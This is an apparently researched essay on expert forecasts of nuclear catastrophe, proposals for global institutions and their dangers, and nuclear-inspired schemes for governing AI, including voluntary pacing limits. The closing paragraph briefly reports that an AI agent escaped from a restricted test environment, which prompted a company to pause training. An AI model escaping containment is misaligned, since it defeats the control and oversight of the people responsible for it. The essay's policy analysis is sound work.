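Williams and colleagues told participants to count only what a policy would cause, and to ignore what its adoption might reveal about relations between countries. Studies of real treaties have a similar selection problem, and nobody can tell how well participants followed this instruction.

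The table gives the median answers. The figures in brackets show the chance of adoption if a non-profit group had $500 million to promote the policy.

| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance of adoption, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% (25%) | 10% (18%) |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15% (30%) | 7% (10%) |
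| Limits on AI in nuclear command | 20% | 7% | 20% (30%) | 9% (12%) |
| Test ban ratified | 10% | 5% | 6.5% (10%) | 5% (7%) |
| End of the president's sole authority | 10% | 3% | 10% (20%) | 4% (5%) |
| Treaty on bomb material | 9% | 3% | 5% (6.5%) | 5% (9%) |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | Not asked | Not asked |

If the six policies worked independently, the experts' separate estimates would combine to a cut of about 65%. They gave 50% for the whole package, which suggests they expected some overlap. That makes sense because several of the policies deal with misunderstandings and false alarms. The superforecasters' separate estimates would combine to only 36%, less than the 42% they gave for the whole package, so the answers are not exactly consistent.

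Supporters of the network often cited the Cuban missile crisis to show why leaders need to communicate well. Sceptics replied that some governments already leave hotlines unanswered, that a leader could use the network to spread false information, and that it would do nothing about the causes of conflict. Nobody whose answers Williams and colleagues analysed expected the network to increase the overall risk, but 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought that ending the president's sole authority would do so, by slowing decisions in a crisis or weakening deterrence.

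The main objection to failsafe reviews was that accidents and false alarms are a small part of the danger, but forecasters disagree about this. In 2022, a team of professional forecasters at the prediction platform Metaculus thought an accident or false alarm was the most likely route to nuclear escalation in the war in Ukraine. Some participants in the 2024 survey also doubted that every country would review its forces equally well. Sagan's evidence that American commands concealed mistakes and kept risky procedures somewhat supports that doubt, as well as the case for having outsiders carry out the reviews.

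### A large effect and a small chance of adoption

Halving the experts' 5% estimate would leave 2.5%, but governments are very unlikely to adopt all six policies. The chance that they adopt all six cannot be higher than the chance that they adopt the least likely one, which the median expert put at 5%.

If the network alone has a 15% chance of adoption and would cut risk by 25%, it lowers the expected risk by 3.75%, from 5% to about 4.8%. With $500 million of funding, the expected cut rises to 6.25%. The superforecasters' figures give an expected cut of 1.5% without the funding and 2.7% with it. If each of the six policies had the chance of adoption that experts gave it, and the policies worked independently, the expected cut would be about 12%, compared with 50% if governments were certain to adopt them all.

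These calculations are rough because they multiply medians that may come from different people. A 25% cut from 5% is 1.25 percentage points, but when Williams and colleagues calculated the reduction for the network separately for each expert, the median was 0.85 points. They also caution against using the results to estimate cost-effectiveness. A nuclear war could kill far more than 10 million people, and preventing the worst cases may account for much of a policy's value.

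The forecast chances of adoption were low partly because the network and the reviews counted as adopted only if all nine nuclear-armed states took part. Some participants thought North Korea and Israel were unlikely to conduct reviews. If each of the nine governments independently had an 80% chance of conducting one, the chance of all nine doing so would be about 13%. A forecast of 15% is therefore compatible with most governments conducting a review. Unlike the network, a review is useful even if no other country conducts one, so partial adoption of the reviews could still bring much of the benefit.

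Agreements between two countries may also be easier to reach. Ten experts gave regular high-level nuclear talks between the United States and China a 45% chance of happening and expected them to cut the risk by 25% if they did. That is an expected cut of about 11%, three times the network's, though ten people are too few for a reliable comparison. Another 25 experts gave median forecasts for a successor to New START of a 20% chance of adoption and a 20% cut in risk if adopted, for an expected cut of 4%.

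Preventing particular wars might matter as much as any of these safeguards. The median expert on the subject put the chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030 at 25%, and the risk of a nuclear catastrophe if it did at 2.3 times the overall estimate. For somebody who held both views, futures with an invasion would contain more than half of the total risk, and the risk without one would be about 43% lower than their overall estimate, which is close to the effect of all six policies. However, participants did not have to separate cause from correlation in these answers, so part of the difference could come from the tensions that led to the invasion rather than the invasion itself.

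By contrast, the median participant's estimate was the same whether or not the leaders of rival countries held a summit. This is a reason to expect little from November's meeting in Shenzhen unless specific agreements follow.

### Carnegie's escalation workshops

One way to understand such estimates is to break a war into steps, as Hellman did. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, describe a pilot study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. In 2024 they brought together 36 experts for three workshops, on North Korea, Russia and China. Participants read about invented crises set in 2029, each of which began with 25 deaths, and estimated how likely it was to climb five steps:

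1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary attacks an American state with nuclear weapons.

For one Chinese scenario, participants' estimates of the probability of reaching the last step, all-out nuclear war, differed by a factor of 100 billion billion. If that crisis happened once a second, the average wait for such a war would be about eleven seconds by one participant's figures and more than 2,000 times the present age of the universe by another's.

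Multiplying the probabilities of several steps magnifies ordinary disagreements about each one. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets an overall chance of one in 100,000, while someone who gives each 1% gets one in 10 billion. Kwong and colleagues believe the spread in estimates comes mainly from real disagreement about how wars escalate. The method probably contributed too, since they acknowledge that some participants struggled with conditional probabilities (the chance of one event given that another has happened). They also regret using different countries in each workshop, which made the results hard to compare.

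They calculated how much a 1% fall in the chance of each step would reduce the chance of all-out war. The later steps usually mattered most, especially those after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. But when Kwong and colleagues asked participants for one practical way to make the most important step less likely, the participants often could not think of one and tended to recommend what they would have recommended anyway.

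Hotlines came up at all three workshops. Participants recognized that an adversary might refuse to answer, that fighting could cut the connection, and that leaders might not believe what they heard, but they generally agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Kwong and colleagues also suggest trying to prevent nuclear alerts early in a crisis. The participants' figures implied that if an adversary went on alert, there was a 40% to 45% chance that fewer than 100 people had died by then. Governments have gone on alert before, which provides some history to learn from.

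### Earlier surveys and the view from 2026

Experts have answered questions like these for decades. The table gives median forecasts from the 2024 survey and four earlier ones. The last column shows each forecast spread evenly over the years it covers. Williams and colleagues give two figures for 2015.

| Year | Experts | Event | Forecast | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
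| 2005 | 79 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2015 | 50 | Nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 5% or 6.8% | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| 2022 | 13 | Nuclear weapons kill over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 110 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |

The yearly figures do not show that the danger fell after 2005, because the two surveys asked about different events. A single bomb would have counted in the 2005 survey, whereas the 2022 question required roughly 800 million deaths. The ten years covered by the 2005 survey passed without an attack, but there would have been an 80% chance of that even if a 20% forecast were right.

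The superforecasters' answers are harder to reconcile. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050 was 1.8%. At a constant rate, that is about 1.3% for the years from 2024 to 2045. Two years later, a different group of superforecasters put the chance of a death toll of 10 million in those years at only 1%, although the smaller disaster must be at least as likely as the larger one. The difference is small, but the answer can depend on who takes part and how the question is framed.

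The 2022 forecasters also disagreed on a starting point. Some began from zero nuclear catastrophes since 1945, and others from the two bombings that year. One team noted that this choice could change the result tenfold or more. Another team reported that people with higher estimates tended to give more weight to the near misses of the Cold War. Expert forecasts are therefore not fully independent of estimates based on those near misses.

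In the newest large survey, *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asked 447 strategists and foresight specialists about the next decade. Some 78% expected nobody to use a nuclear weapon within ten years, up from 52% a year earlier. They were less hopeful about institutions, as 85% expected at least one more country to acquire nuclear weapons and 71% expected the UN to lose influence. The poll ran from 14 November to 5 December 2025, before New START expired. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) warned that the expiry could lead to a new arms race.

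The 78% is the share of respondents who answered that nuclear use would not happen, so it does not imply a 22% chance of use. Respondents who each put the chance at 20% could all have given that answer. Experts have sounded more worried since the treaty lapsed. In *A New Nuclear Age* (Roberts 2026), published in May, they warn that the risk is at its highest in decades, but this is a general judgement, not a probability. There seems to be no comparable survey since the treaty expired, so it is unclear whether the experts' 5% would be higher today.

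### Can anyone forecast twenty years ahead?

Most of the evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from questions that resolved within one to six months. Forecasters who are good at those may have no special skill at predicting what will happen by 2045. Waiting will not do much to show whether the experts or the superforecasters are more accurate, because two decades without a catastrophe would be 95% likely on the experts' median forecast and 99% on the superforecasters'.

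Williams and colleagues tried to judge accuracy sooner by asking participants to predict the median expert's answers, a task that sometimes identifies good forecasters. The results conflicted. The experts who were worst at predicting the group's estimate of catastrophe gave much higher estimates themselves (median 25%), but those who were best at predicting the group's answers about events before 2030 also tended to give higher estimates. More experienced experts expected less from the policies, which may reflect realism or weariness after years of failed negotiations.

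The sample matters too, particularly for forecasts of adoption. Most participants lived in the United States or western Europe, and most experts worked in universities or think tanks. Pakistan was well represented, but very few participants came from Russia, China or the Koreas, whose governments would have to join the network. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list of policies leaned towards restraint. Some experts believe that stronger arsenals would reduce the risk by improving deterrence, but the survey included few policies of that kind.

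It will be easier to check whether governments adopt the safeguards than how much the safeguards reduce risk. The survey's deadlines are the start of 2029 for all nine governments to complete failsafe reviews and the start of 2033 for the communications network. Even if governments adopt both, the forecast 25% and 20% cuts in risk may remain matters of judgement.

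## Designs for stronger global institutions and their dangers

The policies in the 2024 survey were mostly modest changes to nuclear command and diplomacy. Some scholars think such changes will never be enough while rival states answer to no higher authority, and have proposed institutions that would bind every government. These institutions might reduce the yearly risk much further, but they would be harder to create and could do great harm if they failed or if the wrong people gained control of them.

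### What a global system would have to do

A system for preventing global catastrophes has to detect dangers, decide what to do about them, enforce its decisions, adapt to new technology and survive political change. Doing one of these well is of little use if the system cannot do another. Inspectors detected North Korea's undeclared plutonium, for example, but nobody could make the country give up its programme.

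In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2020), Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes surveyed the international rules on catastrophic risks. They found many rules on nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, and chemical and biological weapons, though they doubted that all of them worked. They found mostly gaps for AI, asteroids, supervolcanoes and solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight into space). The table applies the five functions to some of these risks as of late 2026, and to ozone loss for comparison.

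| Risk | Detecting | Deciding | Enforcing | Adapting | Surviving political change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Satellites and inspectors | Security Council, with vetoes | Sanctions, but hardly ever on great powers | Slow | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force since 1970, but New START has expired |
| Biological weapons | No inspectors | Consensus | Very weak | Ban covers new germs | In force since 1975 |
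| Pandemics | Depends on governments' reports | WHO can only advise | None | New agreement unfinished | United States has left the WHO |
| Climate change | Good | Each country sets its own target | None | New targets every five years | United States has left the Paris Agreement twice |
| Ozone loss | Good, with some gaps | Two-thirds vote possible | Trade limits | Good | In force since 1989 |
| Asteroids | Good for large ones | Advice only | None | Good | Relies heavily on NASA |
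| Solar geoengineering | Partial | No dedicated body | None | None | No dedicated treaty |

Some global risks can be reduced without international rules. There is no asteroid treaty, but NASA can pay for telescopes and share the results with everyone. The lack of rules matters more for solar geoengineering, because one country could start cooling the planet alone and change the weather everywhere.

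Kemp and Rhodes suggest exploring "tail risk treaties", under which governments would quickly step up action when early warning signs appeared. They would agree on the response before they knew when they would need it or who would bear most of the cost. The asteroid network has a similar rule for notifying the UN when the chance of an impact passes 1%, though it commits nobody to act.

### Four designs

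Most existing arrangements are treaties that each cover a single technology. Governments give up relatively little by joining them, and if one treaty collapses, the others may carry on. But they can take decades to establish. The treaty that created chemical weapons inspectors took effect in 1997, 82 years after the first large gas attack of the First World War. A new technology may go unrestrained until governments negotiate a treaty for it.

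The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes restraining all states at once without creating a world state. According to Jebari and Adler, he accepts that states with weapons of mass destruction cannot be safe without some common authority, but he does not want to concentrate those weapons in one place. States would instead take them off alert, keep their parts separate and slow the steps needed to use them. Using them would require the agreement of several independent authorities, like the two-person rule for launching a missile but between governments. If foreign officers held one of the keys to a country's warhead store, its leaders could still break in, but other countries would have warning. The design would need very good verification, because a secret stock of weapons would become more valuable as everyone else's became harder to use.

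The political scientist Alexander Wendt predicts a world state with a monopoly on legitimate force, perhaps within about 200 years. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), he argues that groups want others to recognise them as equals and will sometimes risk their safety for it. Unequal recognition is unstable because those at the bottom resist, and those at the top get little satisfaction from the respect of people they look down on. He therefore expects states to accept one another's right to exist, and then to join together against any state that threatens the rest. Because a state could still leave such an arrangement, he concludes that only a world state could guarantee recognition permanently. This plausibly explains why empires meet resistance, but a world state might not satisfy everyone, since many national minorities still struggle for recognition inside existing states.

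In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been good or mixed, but one could be a "black ball" that by default destroys any civilisation that draws it. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, for example, somebody among billions of people would use one, and deterrence aimed at governments would not help. This is the situation in Sotos's model when the number of people able to end civilisation is very large.

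Bostrom considers two remedies: policing that can stop almost any individual, and global governance that can stop any state. In the most extreme version of the policing, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for signs of weapon-making, and officers check anything suspicious and can intervene within minutes. Even if the software wrongly flagged only one person in a million each day, officers would have about 8,000 false alarms a day to check worldwide. Bostrom thinks governments might prepare the capacity for such a system without using it, but he does not say they should build it now. He acknowledges that even preparing the capacity would carry a risk of tyranny.

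### Is a world system of governance likely?

Jebari and Adler argue that some form of world governance will probably emerge if humanity does not die out first. They do not predict whether it will look like Deudney's design, Wendt's or a much stronger version of the European Union. They think any of these would reduce extinction risk enough to support the time of perils hypothesis. The reduction would last for centuries or perhaps millennia, but not necessarily for millions of years.

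They expect most of the reduction to come from better relations between great powers. Only a war between great powers is likely to involve enough nuclear weapons to threaten extinction. Rivalry is also dangerous in peacetime, because it encourages governments to develop weapons quickly and in secret, as the Soviet Union did with smallpox. A world system could also penalise countries that leave the work to others and free up money now spent on armed forces. Governments spent $2.4 trillion on their armed forces in 2023, and 1% of that would be more than 200 times the yearly budget of the chemical weapons inspectorate.

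This is a good reply to Thorstad, who counted only how much more a unified world would care about extinction. But even without wars between states, a world state could have a civil war, and its factions might seize whatever weapons it held.

The prediction that such a system will emerge is weaker. Jebari and Adler draw on three schools of international relations. Some realists, who think states mainly seek security, expect the fear of nuclear weapons to push states towards a common authority. Constructivists such as Wendt emphasise ideas and identities. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy to bind countries ever more tightly.

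Agreement among the three adds less than it might seem to. If four rival theories are equally likely to be right, and three imply an 80% chance of a world system while the fourth implies none, the overall chance is 60%. Adding more theories that imply an 80% chance cannot raise the overall chance above 80% unless the theories rest on separate evidence.

The realist John Mearsheimer holds a view like the fourth. He argues that powerful states use institutions to pursue their own interests, so other states will not entrust their security to institutions, and that oceans make it too hard for any country to conquer the world. Jebari and Adler reply that satellites, drones and cyberattacks have made distance less of an obstacle. That answers the point about oceans, but creating a world system by conquest might require the kind of war the system was supposed to prevent. They largely leave it to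 liberals to answer Mearsheimer's more important objection, about institutions.

Their evidence on timing is also mixed. They point out that trade grew from about 25% of world GDP in 1972 to 63% in 2022, but most of that rise had happened by 2008. They also cite the International Criminal Court, founded in 2002, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it. A longer wait would also be more dangerous. At Ord's estimated risk of one in six per century, the chance of surviving Wendt's 200 years is about 69%, while the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about 16%.

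The system would also have to last. To show that it would, Jebari and Adler rely mainly on the theorists who predict it. At the 0.7% yearly rate at which international organisations have ended, it would have only a 3% chance of lasting 500 years. It might do better, because it would make wars between great powers less likely, and such wars have ended many organisations. But there is no record of anything similar to learn from.

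### The danger of permanent tyranny

An institution that is hard to abolish is also hard to remove if a tyrant captures it. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a world government could make tyranny permanent. Nazi Germany fell because other countries defeated it. Soviet leaders lost faith in their system partly because they saw that the West was richer. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies, and its people would have nowhere to flee and no better-run country to compare it with.

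Caplan guesses that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if only one country is left.

A calculation with guessed numbers helps show when a world government might be worth the danger. Suppose that it would cut existential risk by 90% but have a 25% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny within a thousand years, and that such a tyranny would be as bad as extinction. If existential risk without a world government is one in six per century, creating one would lower the chance of either disaster over a thousand years from about 84% to 37%. If the risk is only 1% per century, creating one would raise that chance from about 10% to 26%. The two options are equally dangerous when the risk is about 3% per century.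 The case for a world government therefore depends on the level of existential risk without one, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

Deudney's design is partly a response to this objection, since no single authority could use the weapons. Smaller institutions can separate powers too. The chemical weapons inspectorate can name an attacker but can't arrest anyone, so capturing it would give a dictator little power. Another protection is to make powers expire unless members renew them, but New START shows that good safeguards can expire too.

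### Mistakes on a global scale

Central control would also make some mistakes worse. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries tried different policies and could learn from one another's errors. A world authority that chose the wrong policy might impose it everywhere, leaving no country to show that a different policy worked better.

Whether a single global authority is safer than many independent countries depends on how many successes or failures it takes to decide the outcome. Suppose there are ten countries, each with an independent 10% chance of making a serious mistake, and a single authority would have the same error rate. If one country's success is enough to protect everyone, as with inventing a vaccine, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion, compared with 10% for the single authority. But if one country's failure is enough to cause a disaster, as with the escape of an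 engineered virus, the chance that at least one of the ten fails is 65%, while the single authority's is still 10%. This favours common rules for dangerous laboratories, and several independent teams for vaccines and asteroid defence.

A strong institution may also encourage people to take more risks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can increase the total danger, because rivals respond by releasing less mature systems sooner. If a safeguard halves the risk of each release but leads companies to release three times as many systems, the total risk rises by about half. The institution can reduce this problem by limiting total dangerous activity as well as setting safety standards, and by publishing its own failures.

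### Who decides which risks matter?

Whoever runs a powerful global institution has to decide which dangers justify using its powers. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that research on existential risk gives a small and unusual group too much influence over that decision. They call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach", which combines the view that people should aim to maximise total well-being, the hope that technology will transform human beings, and the belief that the distant future matters most.

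Their best example is one of Bostrom's definitions of existential risk, which includes permanently failing to reach a very advanced level of technology. Under that definition, a billion years of peaceful and sustainable life without much technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, just as extinction would. Most people would probably not see the two as similar. An authority that used this definition might force through a dangerous technology to avoid stagnation, while one that cared only about survival might ban it.

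Cremer and Kemp also argue that the field draws its researchers mostly from a few elite universities and much of its money from very rich donors. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers in one survey identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judges actions by their results. Cremer and Kemp accept that none of this shows the outlook is wrong, but they worry that a narrow group may recommend responses that make the world more dangerous. They propose using a wider range of methods and giving the public more say, through deliberation as well as surveys.

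One reply is that the public may not have time to deliberate in an emergency, and that some information about weapons must stay secret. These are good reasons to let experts run a warning centre, but weaker reasons to let them decide in advance what the centre may do. Democracy also has no simple form at the global level. If every UN member had one vote, countries with less than 5% of the world's people could form a majority. If votes were allocated by population, India and China together would have more than a third of them, and future generations would have no vote under either system.

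The objection is much stronger against some institutions than others. Hardly anyone needs a say in the format of a missile notification, but billions of people would have reason to demand a say before wearing the surveillance cameras Bostrom describes.

### How stability can preserve danger

An arrangement can last because it seems to work, even as the danger it creates accumulates. Matthew Rendall, who expects nuclear deterrence to fail eventually, argues that the world became locked into deterrence in this way. In the 1940s, when control might still have been possible, people disagreed about how dangerous the bomb was. By the time the danger was widely accepted, armed forces and alliances had come to depend on the bomb. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone understands its effects.

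Deterrence also appeals to each generation because it may make major wars rarer, even though it would make the next one much worse. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there is a 1% chance each year of a war that kills 50 million people, and that with them there is a 0.1% chance of one that kills 2 billion. The weapons raise the expected number of deaths from 500,000 a year to 2 million. But a leader with five years in office faces about a 5% chance of war without them and only 0.5% with them. Every later leader faces the same choice, and if they all keep the weapons, the chance of a nuclear war within 500 years is about 39%.

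Voters put little pressure on leaders to change this. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that nuclear war could well kill them, but few name it as one of their country's main problems. They tend to see it as distant or beyond their control.

Short-sightedness is probably only part of the explanation, because even a far-sighted government might not dare to disarm while its rivals kept their weapons. South Africa's disarmament and the large cuts to nuclear arsenals since 1986 show that the lock-in is incomplete, although none of the five original nuclear powers has given up its weapons.

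Solar geoengineering could create a similar trap. A programme might keep the planet cool for decades while greenhouse gases continued to build up. If a war or pandemic then interrupted it, temperatures could rise very quickly.

Institutions can strengthen this kind of lock-in. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's indefinite extension did so by removing a deadline that had put pressure on the nuclear powers. A better design would make the safeguard permanent but let permission for the dangerous activity expire unless members renew it. The nuclear powers would probably have refused such terms, but countries may accept them more readily for a technology that none of them depends on yet.

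### Nuclear models for governing AI

Artificial intelligence is a hard test for these designs because it changes within months, private companies build it, and governments see it as a source of power. Many proposals borrow from nuclear history, and Hatz reviews 43 works that do so. The most popular model is the IAEA. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a 2023 post, OpenAI's leaders also had the IAEA in mind when they called for an international oversight body. They wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI, but said they did not yet know how to design such a process.

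Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains how national and international controls on AI could work together. Governments would require companies to report and assess their largest training runs, which use thousands of chips to process data and produce a new model. An international agency would check that each country's rules met a common standard. Countries whose rules fell short would lose access to the most advanced chips, much as countries outside the ozone treaty lost access to its members' CFCs. Many steps in making these chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers.

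Checking might not require revealing many secrets. In one proposal that Belfield describes, auditors send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run cannot answer in time, and the auditors learn only whether it is in use. If this worked, it would provide the kind of limited monitoring that Coe and Vaynman think rivals can accept. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose going further by building limits into the chips, so that they could not carry out a training run above a certain size.

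Hatz lists several weaknesses in the comparison with nuclear weapons. Software is easier to copy and hide than uranium, and a stolen model can spread without another training run. No event has persuaded governments of the danger of AI as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. China could also see a system built on American export controls as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to make a rival's lead permanent. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because it shows which nuclear arrangements would not work for AI.

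The most serious technical problem is that developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if large improvements in algorithms made huge training runs unnecessary. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model halved every year, it would fall to about 3% of its original level in five years, and many more companies could afford it. Al Ramiah and colleagues want experts to revise the limits regularly, but revisions only help if the experts notice the change in time and governments act on their advice.

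Official efforts are far behind these plans. The UN's scientific panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's version of the Collingridge dilemma, in which it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Governments, companies and researchers were due to meet in Geneva the following week for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day event, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). In November, new co-chairs were preparing a second Dialogue, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urged them to build it around the panel's findings. The panel could help detect dangers, but neither it nor the Dialogue can inspect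 a company or enforce a rule.

### Voluntary limits on AI

Companies have begun to propose limits of their own. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

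OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so a lower number means better prediction. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own figures and offered to work together on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls perplexity an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, so it misses what models gain in the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A limit would therefore encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, and they could use the wait to find better training methods.

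*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) shows the size of that gap by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that did about equally well on the first-stage measure. GPT-4o scored 127 for overall capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated them as the same.

AI models might also reach a fixed limit much sooner than the people who set it expected. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's test fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Models would take about four and a half years to reach a limit set 0.1 below the latest model's value at the old rate, but less than eight months at the new one.

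Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes and reports measures of how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company also plans to let outside evaluators work inside it and report incidents. This would make the numbers harder to fake, though a company can normally remove evaluators it has invited.

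Legislation could remove that choice. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out principles for it proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including compulsory risk assessments, outside audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. But one country's law would not bind developers elsewhere, and voluntary limits bind only those who accept them. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. Constantin reports that OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Companies that did not pause had that time to catch up.
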